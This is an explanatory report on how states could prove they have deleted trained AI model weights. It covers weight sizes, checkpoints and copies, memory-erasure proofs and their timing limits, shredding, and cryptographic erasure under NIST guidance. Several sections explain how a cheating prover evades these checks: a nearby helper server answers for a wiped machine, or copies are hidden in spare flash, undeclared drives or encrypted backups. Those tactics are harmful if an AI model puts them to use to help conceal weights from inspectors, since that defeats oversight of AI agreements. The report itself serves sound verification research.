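# Verifiable deletion, escrow and international custody of AI model weights

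## What has to be proved when a state says it has removed a trained model?

Verifiable deletion of AI model weights means giving another party good reason to believe that a trained AI model no longer exists in usable form. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with a small amount of code they make up the working model. Interest in the subject comes from proposals for international limits on AI development. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and a state completes one anyway. Under pressure, it announces that it has erased the result. Other governments then have to decide what would count as evidence, knowing that the thing in question is a set of files and that copying files takes minutes. (Removing one person's data from a model, the task that *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) and *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) address, is a different problem,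 because there the model itself survives.)

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish the prover from the verifier. The prover is the state trying to show that it has kept an agreement, here by showing that the weights are gone. The verifier is the state or international body that checks. The paper assumes that the prover wants to look compliant but will cheat wherever it expects to get away with it. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. That is roughly how a suspicious government would see a rival that had already completed a prohibited training run.

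The situation is still hypothetical, because no agreement known to be in force in late 2026 requires a state to delete weights. The Council of Europe's convention on AI aims to keep uses of the technology consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories by June (Council of Europe, 2026), but in October the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one ratification, by the European Union, and no date of entry into force (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, according to the US Treasury secretary, their leaders agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions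 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A nine-government accord from the same month is about protecting AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, has published a draft treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development, but no government has adopted it.

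### How large the weights are

A developer trains a large model on thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, over weeks or months. The result is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Its size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. One trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte (TB) at 8 bits each, or 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. One portable drive can hold 1 TB, and a link of 100 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, can carry it in 80 seconds.

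Current models are in this range. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the storage format as MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per weight plus a small overhead for scaling factors, so the weights take up about 1.4 TB. The news site gentic.news described a 754-billion-parameter model whose weights took up 1.51 TB, or 2 bytes per parameter. K3 has nearly four times as many parameters but needs about the same space.

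| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Approximate size | Time over a 100 Gbit/s link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 trillion | 8 | 1 TB | 80 seconds |
| Worked example, compressed | 1 trillion | 4 | 0.5 TB | 40 seconds |
| 754-billion-parameter model | 754 billion | 16 | 1.5 TB | 2 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 TB | just under 2 minutes |

The leading closed developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but size hardly affects how easily a copy can be hidden. A model ten times the size of K3, at the same precision, would take up 14 TB, which fits on one large hard disk and can be sent over the link in less than 19 minutes.

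### What counts as a copy, and where copies sit

A training run leaves behind more than the finished weights. Developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals, so that they do not have to start over after a hardware failure. A checkpoint meant for resuming training also holds the training algorithm's running statistics, and in common set-ups it takes at least 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a trillion-parameter model. Someone who only wants to use the model can take the weights without the statistics.

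Proof of removal also has to cover compressed versions of the model, which are usually made by quantisation, or rounding each weight to fewer bits. Verifiers should not assume that a compressed version is a poor substitute for the original. The official version of K3 is compressed, because Moonshot AI trained the model with 4-bit weights in mind from the fine-tuning stage onward.

Whoever drafts an order to delete "the model" also has to specify which of its descendants the order covers. A developer can continue training existing weights, and the new model keeps most of what the old one had learned. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, builds on K3 with further reinforcement learning (training by reward) for coding, financial research and long agent tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The company's earlier *Kimi K2.5* (2026)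 also came from continued training, on roughly 15 trillion pieces of text and image data. K2.5's model card also appears under another user's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in a repository labelled as a duplicate. An inspector comparing digital fingerprints of files would catch an exact duplicate but miss a descendant, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

A model in use sits in the memory of the accelerators, usually with each chip holding a slice, or shard. There are also copies on the storage system that feeds those chips, in backups, at every site that serves the model to users, and sometimes on the machines of staff who study or modify it. A serving site can be as small as one machine. The K3 model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as a compatible platform, and that server's eight chips have roughly 2 TB of fast memory in total, enough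 to hold and run the whole model.

A prohibited training run would probably be spread over more sites than a legal one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that states trying to evade a ban on large training runs would do so covertly, for instance by spreading the work over many smaller data centres. In one common form of distributed training, every site keeps a full copy of the weights, so a run across a dozen sites would leave the verifier with a dozen complete copies to account for, even if no one had tried to hide any.

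### Three claims that sound alike

A government that announces "we have deleted the model" could mean any of three things, and they need very different evidence.

The state could mean that a particular device is empty. An inspector can visit the device, and this is the only one of the three claims that a technical test of the device can settle. For example, a proof of secure erasure is a protocol in which a device's responses show that it has overwritten its whole memory.

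A state's claim that it has removed a model could mean that no usable copy exists anywhere. An encrypted file whose key nobody has is not usable, and neither is one shard out of eight. But the claim still covers every drive inside and outside the country, including drives the verifier doesn't know about.

A state's claim to have removed a model could also mean that the capability will not soon return. Even a state that has destroyed every copy still has the people who built the model, and perhaps the code, the training data and the chips. Nuclear inspectors use the term breakout time for roughly how long a state would need to produce a weapon, and Harack and colleagues note that it affects how often inspectors have to look. A deleted model also has a breakout time, which is how long the state would need to recreate the capability. If that is a few weeks, deletion delays the capability's return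 by only a few weeks.

None of these claims implies the next. A state can erase a model from every known device and still have copies on unknown ones, or destroy every copy and still have the means to make another. Making a model hard to retrain also doesn't guarantee that existing copies are gone, which matters for bargaining. A state could give up its chips but keep a copy of the old model.

Instead of destroying the weights, a state might offer to disable them or place them in custody. Destruction means overwriting the weights or wrecking the media that hold them. Disabling keeps the data but makes it unusable, for instance by encrypting the files and destroying the key, which is called cryptographic erasure. Custody keeps the weights usable, but under physical or cryptographic control that the state no longer exercises alone. A state might prefer custody because the model cost a great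 deal to train, or because investigators want to examine it, and other states might dislike it for the same reasons. The choice matters for the declared copy, since destruction is final and custody can end when the agreement does, but none of these measures affects a copy the state has kept hidden.

### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency check a state's nuclear declarations for correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and completeness (whether it declared everything that exists). A prover that has removed a model might list four storage systems and two serving sites and report that it has wiped all six. That report is correct if all six are empty, and complete if no other system or site ever held the model.

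Harack and colleagues point out that showing that something exists is often straightforward. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a lot of material of different kinds to give credible evidence that it lacks one. The same goes for objects, sites and teams. A state can open a declared laboratory to inspection, but it has no comparable way to show that no other laboratory exists.

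Harack and colleagues list three ways inspectors cope. Inspectors base their work on declarations, because these are limited in number and contain concrete claims. At the same time, they search for omissions and inconsistencies, which also deters cheating. They also use inputs that exist in known, finite quantities. If a verifier knows that a state owns 100,000 accelerators and can account for the activity of 98,000, any secret activity can use at most the remaining 2,000. Harack and colleagues caution that secret chip production would make this calculation wrong.

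This last method does not work for weights, because copying them uses up nothing that anyone counts and leaves the original in place, so the accounts show no deficit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* distinguishes data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share, from computing hardware, which is physical, measurable and open to control. Weights belong in the first group because they are data. The board's list of what could be verified includes the quantity of computing power, its location, training practices and adherence to declared protocols, but not the number of copies of a model.

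Completeness also matters more here than in many earlier agreements. States accepted a Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol partly because, as Harack and colleagues explain, the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. A state that hid one per cent of a chemical arsenal would keep only that one per cent, but a state that hides one of a hundred copies of a model keeps the entire model and can replace the other copies within hours.

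A more thorough search would have to include the places a state least wants foreigners to see, because those are where it would hide a drive. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose the apparatus protecting his regime, which Harack and colleagues give as an example of the trade-off between transparency and security. A state that refuses entry to a building may therefore be hiding a copy, or it may only be protecting other secrets.

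### Why a test of declared machines cannot rule out a copy

There is a simple argument that limits what any inspection of declared equipment can achieve, however good the technology.

Take two histories. In one, the state finishes training, makes no copy outside its declared machines, and wipes them in front of inspectors. In the other it does exactly the same, except that a week before the inspectors arrive someone copies the weights to a drive and carries it away. Reading a file does not alter it, and the declared machines end up in the same condition either way. The result of a test on those machines can depend only on their condition and on whatever random challenges the verifier chooses. So for every possible result *r*,

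P(*r* | no copy elsewhere) = P(*r* | copy elsewhere).

If machines are equally likely to pass a test whether or not a hidden copy exists, then by Bayes' rule their passing doesn't change the odds that there is one. A verifier who put the chance of a hidden copy at 30 per cent before the test should still put it at 30 per cent afterwards, even if every machine passed.

Copying often leaves traces, such as access logs, counters on drives and records of network traffic. But the prover owns the machines and has had time to edit the logs or replace the drives, so the traces help only where something outside its control recorded them at the time. The argument does not apply to evidence from outside the declared machines. The results of monitoring egress, meaning data that leaves a facility by network or on physical media, can differ between the two histories, as can intelligence and staff testimony.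 Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, and at least one employee would have to know about a hidden copy.

Testing the declared machines is still worthwhile because it establishes correctness and leaves a cheating state dependent on a copy that it must store, conceal and eventually run somewhere. The prover's willingness to be tested is only weak evidence that it has deleted every copy, because a state with a copy elsewhere loses little by agreeing.

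### When the verifier arrived

How much the copying argument hurts depends on how long the weights existed before anyone was watching.

Deletion is easiest to verify when inspectors have monitored the training run from its start. A monitored run can still break a limit, for example by using more computing power than its operator declared, or because the parties tighten the rules while it is under way. But because the verifier's equipment was in place before there were any trained weights to steal, the state has to prove only that nothing the size of the weights crossed a known boundary between known dates, rather than that no copy exists anywhere. That is still hard to establish. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work similarly suggests that monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be feasible if developers can secure the weights against theft in a small number of data centres.

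Deletion is harder to prove when inspectors find a training run midway. Suppose training was due to last 90 days, the developer saved a checkpoint every day, and inspectors arrive on day 60. The developer has already saved sixty checkpoints without inspectors watching, and the latest contains two thirds of the planned training. A prover that had sent that checkpoint elsewhere would still need to run a large number of chips for weeks to complete the remaining third, which the verifier has some chance of noticing.

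If a model is discovered only after its training is complete, inspectors have lost the chance to monitor the weights from the start. The weights have existed unobserved for some time, perhaps in several compressed versions, and models derived from them may already be in use. At 80 seconds per terabyte, a single link could have sent out a trillion-parameter model more than 32,000 times in a month. A recipient would not have to train the model, and could run one the size of K3 on a single server. For the time before they arrived, inspectors have to rely on the prover's records, what its staff will tell them, and whatever foreign intelligence services happened to collect.

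## Can a machine prove that its memory has been wiped?

Inspectors cannot rely on a declared server's own report that it is empty, because the prover controls the software that produces the report. That software can omit files from a listing or report a wipe that never happened. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier has the device fill its whole memory with data the prover could not have predicted, then checks that the data is there. If the check passes and the memory's size is known, the device has no room left for the old data.

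Nearly all the research on these proofs concerns cheap sensors and household gadgets, and aims to remove malware. The owner of an infected gadget wants it clean as much as the verifier does, but a state with a prohibited model may not want to delete it. Assumptions that are harmless for a thermostat therefore become serious when the prover is a government.

### Filling the memory with random data

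The idea goes back to 2010, when Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, looked for a way to clean small wireless devices that lack special security hardware. In the simplest version of their protocol, the verifier sends enough random bits to fill the device's writable memory, and the device stores them. The device then sends the bits back, and the verifier compares them with its own copy.

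If the device secretly keeps *b* bits of old data, it is *b* bits short of room for the new data, which is random and so cannot be compressed to fit. It has to guess the missing bits, and the chance of getting them all right is 2⁻ᵇ. For 100 bits, that is less than one in 10³⁰. More computing power does not improve this chance, so cryptographers call the guarantee unconditional.

Sending everything in both directions is slow, so Perito and Tsudik had the device reply with only a keyed hash (a short digital fingerprint computed with a key) of the data. The key comes from the last bits that the verifier sends, so the device must store all the data before it can begin the calculation. With an ordinary hash, a cheating device could process the data piece by piece as it arrived and discard each piece. On a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes (KB) of memory, sending the random data took about 59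 seconds, and computing the fingerprint took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

It is cheaper still to check only a random sample of blocks. If a fraction *p* of the blocks is missing, the chance that *k* random checks will hit at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In Perito and Tsudik's example the memory has 5,120 blocks, old data occupies 51 of them, and the verifier checks 512. The formula gives about 99.4 per cent. (The paper prints 99.94, which looks like a slip.)

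All this works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and the attacker has changed only software. Perito and Tsudik note that no software test can give assurance against someone who has modified the hardware. A government that owns a data centre can add memory chips to its machines, unlike a criminal who infects a sensor over the internet.

### Replacing the long message with a short seed

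In the 2010 protocol, the device still has to receive as much random data as it has memory. In *One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (2011), Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs found a way to send a short random seed instead and let the device compute the data that fills its memory. The danger is that a device that can quickly compute any block of this data from the seed does not have to store the blocks. It can keep the seed and its old data, and calculate each answer when the verifier asks.

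The filling therefore has to come from a calculation that needs a lot of memory. *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (2010), a preprint of the same work, describes hash functions that a machine cannot compute if its storage is below a set size, but can compute with slightly more. The construction uses a graph, here a set of numbered points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Every point has a label, which the device gets by hashing the point's number together with the labels of all the points with arrows leading into it:

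L(*v*) = H(*v*, L(*p*₁), …, L(*p*ₖ)).

Computing a label requires the labels of all the points leading into it. Theorists model this as a pebble game, in which a pebble on a point means that its label is in memory. A player may put a pebble on a point only when every point leading into it has one, and has only as many pebbles as the memory can hold labels. On a well-chosen graph, a player with too few pebbles has to keep recomputing earlier labels, and the verifier notices the delay.

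This protocol is slow for large memories. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* that its running time grows with the square of the memory size, so a million times more memory takes a million million times longer. In 2014, Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias reduced this to slightly more than proportional growth, but according to Gil-Pons and colleagues, their protocol provably erases only 1/32 of the memory. On an eight-chip server with 2 TB of fast memory, the guarantee would cover about 63 GB, and the whole of Kimi K3, at 1.4 TB, could remain in the rest.

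### How an outside helper defeats the test

The protocols described so far also need what Perito and Tsudik call radio silence, meaning that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. Without it, the device can easily cheat by sending the random data to a partner with spare memory and leaving its own contents alone. In a data centre, the partner could be the next server in the rack. When the verifier requests a block, the device fetches it from the partner and passes it on, so it passes the test without erasing anything.

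Perito and Tsudik suggested that the verifier could jam the radio signals of other devices. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objected that attackers can get round jamming and that it may be illegal in some wireless bands. He proposed timing the replies instead, a technique called distance bounding. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives a time *t* after the question must come from within a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. For a delay of one microsecond, that distance is 150 metres.

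Trujillo-Rasua also proved that a verifier needs some such restriction. In a formal model that assumes perfect cryptography, no protocol works if the helper can be arbitrarily close to the verifier, but for any minimum distance greater than zero, some protocol works. The model does not give the probability that the verifier is fooled, and analysis with it failed to detect an attack on the 2019 protocol in which a cheating device frees memory by discarding stored items it can no longer be asked about.

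Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) pointed out that attack in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* and supplied the missing probabilities. They allow any amount of communication between the helper and the device, as long as the link is too slow for a question and its answer to make the round trip within the time limit.

Their definition of security is a game of *r* rounds against two cooperating attackers, the device under test and a distant attacker with unlimited computing power and storage. Before each round, the distant attacker, who knows everything the verifier has sent so far, may load the device with up to *M* bits of any data it chooses. The verifier then asks for a randomly chosen block. The device has to answer from those *M* bits alone, making at most *q* calls to the hash function, and the attackers win if every answer is correct. If the device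 keeps old data, *M* must be smaller than its full memory, so the protocol is secure if attackers with this smaller *M* rarely win.

If the memory has *m* blocks of *w* bits each, the main bound for the graph-based protocol is

P(attackers win) ≤ (⌈*M*/*w*⌉ / *m*)ʳ + 2⁻ʷ.

With blocks of 256 bits the last term is negligible. The rest is the spot-check formula in another form. A device that sets aside a fraction *p* of its memory for old data can store a fraction 1 − *p* of the blocks, so it survives *r* rounds with probability of about (1 − *p*)ʳ. To find 6 KB of malware in a 100 KB memory with a failure rate below one in a thousand, the verifier needs 112 rounds. (This version of the bound covers attackers who never guess at an answer or a hash input. For attackers who do guess, it is slightly weaker.)

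The bound holds only under the timing condition *q* < γ, where γ is the number of hashes a device would have to compute in sequence to rebuild a block it had deleted. The verifier must set a time limit too short for even the prover's fastest processor to compute γ hashes. Bursuc and colleagues designed graphs in which γ is very large, but which a device can still fill in with almost no spare working memory.

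They also proved a version of the 2010 protocol secure against a distant helper. It needs no hashing and is secure however much computing power the attackers have, but the verifier must again send the full load of random data.

The remote attacker's unlimited storage does no harm when the aim is to remove malware from a device, because a copy of the malware elsewhere doesn't matter. But when the aim is to delete model weights, that storage could hold a hidden copy, which no test of the device can rule out.

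### What happened on real devices

Until 2025 nobody had compared these protocols on the same hardware. Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven of them on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, using a laptop about a metre away, connected by Bluetooth, as the verifier. They erased 2 KB on two devices and up to 8 KB on the third. The table gives total run times with the fastest hash function for each device. It omits a variant of the 2010 protocol by Ghassan Karame and Wenting Li, which took almost the same time as the original.

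| Protocol | Resists a distant helper | Share of memory erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fill, keyed fingerprint (2010) | No | All | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Graph, quadratic time (2011) | No | All | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Graph, faster (2014) | No | 1/32 | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Random fill, timed rounds (2024) | Yes | 90% | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
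| Graph, timed rounds (2024) | Yes | 90% | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Lighter graph, timed rounds (2024) | Yes | 90% | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

The 90 per cent in the last three rows comes from the researchers' choice of 71 timed rounds, which limits a cheater's chance of success to one in a thousand. Guaranteeing 99 per cent would take hundreds of rounds, which they considered inefficient. No protocol was best everywhere. The 2011 design did well despite its quadratic running time because the memories were so small. Network speed mattered more than the earlier theory had suggested. The choice of hash function also made a large difference. On the CC2652, filling 8 KB with the 2024 graph protocol took 2.1 seconds with the chip's built-in hashing circuit and 60 seconds with Ascon, a hash function designed for small devices.

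These experiments show that the protocols run on cheap hardware, but they provide little evidence about servers. One terabyte is 125 million times as much as 8 KB. The test program also erased only a reserved stretch of the device's memory, because erasing more risked overwriting data the program was using.

### Scaling up to a data centre

Suppose the owner of a data centre with 100 petabytes (100,000 TB) of storage has hidden a 1 TB model somewhere in it. Under the 2010 protocol, the verifier would have to send 100 petabytes of random data, or 8 × 10¹⁷ bits. Over a single link of 100 gigabits per second, that would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, and the storage would be out of service throughout.

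More links would shorten this. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, an engineering company's account of its tests on AI hardware, puts the time to send 500 TB to one rack over a 400-gigabit link at two to three hours. The data centre in the example would have 200 such racks, and the verifier could fill them all at the same time from a box next to each. Each box could generate its stream with a cipher, using a key that the prover does not know, so the boxes would not have to store 100 PB between them. Perito and Tsudik similarly proposed replacing the random data with encrypted software, which the device could decrypt and install once it had passed the test.

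Checking takes much less time than filling. The hidden terabyte is one part in 100,000, so *p* = 0.00001. To catch it with 95 per cent probability, the verifier needs enough checks to bring (1 − *p*)ᵏ down to 0.05:

*k* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000.

The checks would take five minutes if run one after another at a thousandth of a second each. A verifier who wanted a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting a copy would need about 690,000 checks. If the copy might have been compressed to half a terabyte, the verifier would need twice as many checks in either case. Spreading the weights in small pieces across many drives doesn't help the prover, as long as the verifier samples from all the blocks in the building.

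The 300,000 checks provide that much assurance only if the device cannot recompute missing blocks before the answer is due. It cannot recompute random data sent from outside, but if it generates the data from a seed, the protocol relies on *q* < γ, which is harder to satisfy on a server than on a microcontroller. Bursuc and colleagues offer a lighter protocol that uses small graphs and is safe as long as the device cannot compute 16 hashes in a round. That assumption is reasonable for a sensor with a slow chip, but Amodo Design measured 40.9 million hashes per second on server hardware. At that rate, 16 hashes take 0.4 microseconds, less than the time a question and answer take to cross a data-centre network. A verifier of AI servers would therefore have to use the heavier graphs.

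The verifier also has to compute the right answers. Amodo Design's method divides the memory into chunks with a separate graph for each, so the verifier can skip any chunk it does not plan to check. In the 100 PB example, though, nearly all of the 300,000 checks would fall in different chunks, and each chunk takes tens of millions of hashes. The total is more than 10¹³ hashes, which would take a single process several days at the measured rate. The verifier can spread the work over many machines or do it before the test begins.

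### Has anyone done this on AI accelerators?

Nobody appears to have published a complete proof of erasure on AI accelerators. Amodo Design has come closest, using the graph method of Bursuc and colleagues. The company first demonstrated the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, by wiping more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of working memory, along with an attached solid-state drive. It then measured how long the method takes to fill memory on a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators.

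Amodo Design first estimated that filling 130 gibibytes of memory (about 140 gigabytes) as a single graph would take about 61 hours of hashing. Most labels in a graph are too easy to recompute to be used as filling, but the device must still calculate them to reach the ones it can use. In this case, it would calculate more than 2,000 labels for every one it kept. Smaller graphs need far fewer of these extra labels, so the company divided the memory into chunks. It assumed that a question and its answer take one millisecond, in which a cheater could compute 40,900 hashes, and chose chunks in which rebuilding a missing label takes at least 65,536. It hashed the accelerators' memory separately, on the accelerators themselves. By extrapolation, filling the memory of one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Amodo Design has not yet reported results for the questioning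 that has to follow.

The 43 minutes do not include overwriting the disks. Amodo Design filled a 1 TB solid-state drive whose advertised write speed was 4,000 megabytes per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged around 160 megabytes per second over the whole drive, so filling it took over an hour and a half. On that basis, a GB200 tray with 15 TB of storage would need about 24 hours, although writing to its drives in parallel might shorten this.

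One millisecond is a cautious allowance when estimating how many hashes a cheater could compute, but it is far too long to catch a helper. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in that time, so a partner 100 kilometres away could in principle send back a stored block before the deadline. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers much finer timing. A server reads its own working memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server's memory over a fast network takes one to two microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection the timing noise would be about a tenth of that, so a probe right next to the server should be able to tell the two apart. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet demonstrated this between two servers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026)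 describes a related test for a single accelerator, which uses hashing speed to distinguish data in the chip's own memory from data held elsewhere and could become one component of an erasure proof.

Timing is less useful for checking disks. Cankaya cites a solid-state drive that Intel called the world's fastest for data centres, with average read times of 3 to 6 microseconds. Another server's memory can return data faster than that. A prover could therefore leave the weights on a disk and have a neighbouring machine respond in its place, and the verifier would detect no delay.

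To stop one machine from helping another, the verifier can fill every device at the same time, leaving no spare room, or unplug the network cables. Unplugging relies on the old assumption that the prover is isolated, but isolation is easier to enforce in a building full of visible cables than around a wireless sensor. Amodo Design also insists on simultaneous wiping, because if the verifier wiped disks one by one, the prover could move the data from disk to disk ahead of the test. Network switches have memory too, and the company lists wiping them as an open problem.

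No machine can overwrite all of its memory, because the wiping program and a minimal operating system have to be stored somewhere. Amodo Design thinks it can get this remainder below one gibibyte. With 15 TB of storage per machine, 100 PB takes about 6,700 machines, and a gibibyte on each adds up to around 7 TB. A prover that could fit its own software into part of that space could spread a complete model across the rest.

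Cutting the power solves much of this problem. Working memory, including the fast memory on accelerators, loses its contents within minutes once the electricity is off. A verifier could fill the disks with random data, switch everything off for an hour, switch it on again and repeat the questions. If the disks are still full of the random data, nobody has moved the weights onto them from working memory in the meantime. This makes elaborate wiping of accelerator memory largely unnecessary for a one-off deletion. Such wiping matters more for Amodo Design's purpose, which is to check that a working data centre runs only what its owner has declared. These checks would have to happen often, so the company wants a wipe to take minutes.

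### Spare flash and undeclared drives

Solid-state drives contain more flash memory than their makers advertise. Flash cells wear out, so the drive's processor, called the controller, keeps spare blocks to replace them. The computer cannot address these blocks directly. When a program overwrites a file, the controller usually writes the new version to a fresh block and clears the old one later, so even a completely full drive may contain remnants of earlier data.

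The reserve is commonly about 7 per cent of a drive's capacity, and more on some models built for heavy use. Across 100 PB of storage, that is 7 PB, enough for 7,000 copies of a 1 TB model. After normal use the reserve would hold only scattered fragments. But a state that can rewrite the controller's software could put the weights there deliberately, and the drive would then pass any number of spot checks, because the verifier checks only the blocks that the drive reports. Cankaya lists the leftover capacity of flash memory among the unanswered questions about memory wiping.

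An undeclared drive is a simpler way to do the same thing. A proof of erasure shows that a machine holds at least a certain amount of random data, but not how much else it could hold. A memory card the size of a fingernail can store a terabyte, and a technician could connect one inside a server case or tape it there unconnected. Cankaya's design relies on guards, a record of everyone who enters, and inspectors who open a random selection of machines and compare them with a reference model. Even after inspection, the design treats any chip that the verifier's side did not make as untrustworthy, because so much can be hidden in a chip.

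### Shredding the drives

If inspectors remove and shred every drive, it no longer matters how the controller would have answered or how much spare flash it had. Destruction also protects against forensic recovery, which a state hoping to get its model back would have the laboratory to attempt. Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues both stress that erasure protocols do not aim to prevent such recovery, because removing malware does not require it.

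Shredding is quick by comparison. At 15 TB per drive, 100 PB is about 6,700 drives, and a machine that shredded one every 30 seconds would finish in 56 hours. The pieces have to be small, because a single flash chip can hold a substantial part of a model, and a shredder meant for ordinary hard disks may leave one intact. The accelerators don't need to be shredded, since their fast memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A state willing to give up a model but not its accelerators might find this acceptable.

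The verifier still has to confirm that every drive went into the shredder. Inspectors can check serial numbers against purchase records and the slots in the racks, but the prover may have kept those records itself, and checking the racks won't find a drive that was removed earlier. The owner will also want to back up customer files and other permitted data before a wipe or a shredding, and a terabyte of encrypted weights would be easy to hide in petabytes of encrypted backups.

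A state that wants its drives back could use commercial wiping machines instead. Tom's Hardware's *The NVMe Destroyinator can wipe 16 NVMe drives simultaneously* describes a 45Drives rack that erases 16 drives at once at up to 64 gigabytes per second and issues a certificate for each. One rack would need at least 18 days to wipe 100 PB, and twenty would need about a day if the drives could keep up. The certificates are meant for an owner who trusts the machine. A foreign inspector would have to bring the machine, fill the drives with random data and read it back. Even then, the inspector would not know what was in the spare flash.

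## Is destroying the encryption key as good as destroying the weights?

Cryptographic erasure means destroying the key to encrypted weights. It makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable at once, including copies in spare flash or on undeclared drives that inspectors have never found. It does not affect unencrypted copies, and it fails completely if anyone has kept the key.

### One key for every copy

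Large storage systems usually have at least two levels of keys. A data key encrypts the files, and a master key encrypts, or wraps, the data key. The master key stays in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts internally and should never release the master key itself. If *W* is the weights, the storage system holds two things:

*C* = Enc(data key, *W*) and *E* = Enc(master key, data key).

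The encrypted weights, *C*, and the encrypted data key, *E*, can both sit on ordinary disks. To load the model, a server sends *E* to the module that holds the master key, gets the data key back and uses it to decrypt *C*. Once someone has wiped the master key, nobody can recover the data key from *E*, so *C* is unreadable to anyone who did not save the data key separately.

A developer can encrypt each checkpoint with its own data key and encrypt all the data keys with one master key, so that wiping the master key disposes of the whole series. Separate data keys also allow selective deletion. If a permitted run crossed its limit on day 60, the parties could destroy the data keys for the later checkpoints and leave the operator with the earlier checkpoints and its customers' files.

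An attacker cannot feasibly guess a 256-bit key. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. A large quantum computer could in theory reduce the search to around 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far too many to be practical.

### The conditions in the US guideline

The usual reference on erasing storage is SP 800-88, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose second revision came out in September 2025. In the public draft from that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, suggest considering cryptographic erasure when the owner of the data

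- encrypted all of it before storing it, including any virtual copies;
- knows where the key is stored and can sanitise those places;
- destroys every copy of the key;
- can also destroy the keys that wrap it;
- knows which commands make the device carry out the erasure.

They advise against the method if someone stored, or may have stored, sensitive data on the device before turning encryption on. They also warn against trusting it where a backup or an escrow service holds a copy of the key, unless the owner is very sure how that copy was handled.

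NIST listed several changes to this part when it announced the final version of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). The guidelines now cover more types of key, refer to an international standard (ISO/IEC 19790) for wiping them, and clarify when an owner may rely on keys managed outside the storage device. A master key in a separate security module is one example of such a key. According to a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software, the final version also calls for encryption of at least 128-bit strength and a detailed record of each erasure.

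NIST wrote these conditions for organisations that want to erase their own data, not for inspectors who distrust the device's owner. For example, Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample statement for drive makers to adapt. It describes a drive with a defect where it stores a key. The drive tries to rewrite that location, continues, and reports success if the rest of the operation succeeded.

### What a training run would have to look like

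For weights, the rule about encrypting before storing means encrypting every checkpoint from the first one on. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint on each of 90 days and encrypts all of them except the one from day 89. Destroying the keys would leave the developer with an almost finished model. The rule also excludes most training runs that are discovered late. A state could encrypt its finished model in front of inspectors and then destroy the key, but the inspectors wouldn't know whether it still had copies made earlier.

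The weights have to be encrypted before they leave the machines that train the model. Encrypting the drives alone is not enough, because a self-encrypting drive decrypts its data whenever an authorised computer reads it. Anyone with normal access can therefore copy unencrypted weights off the drive, and wiping the drive's key later won't affect those copies.

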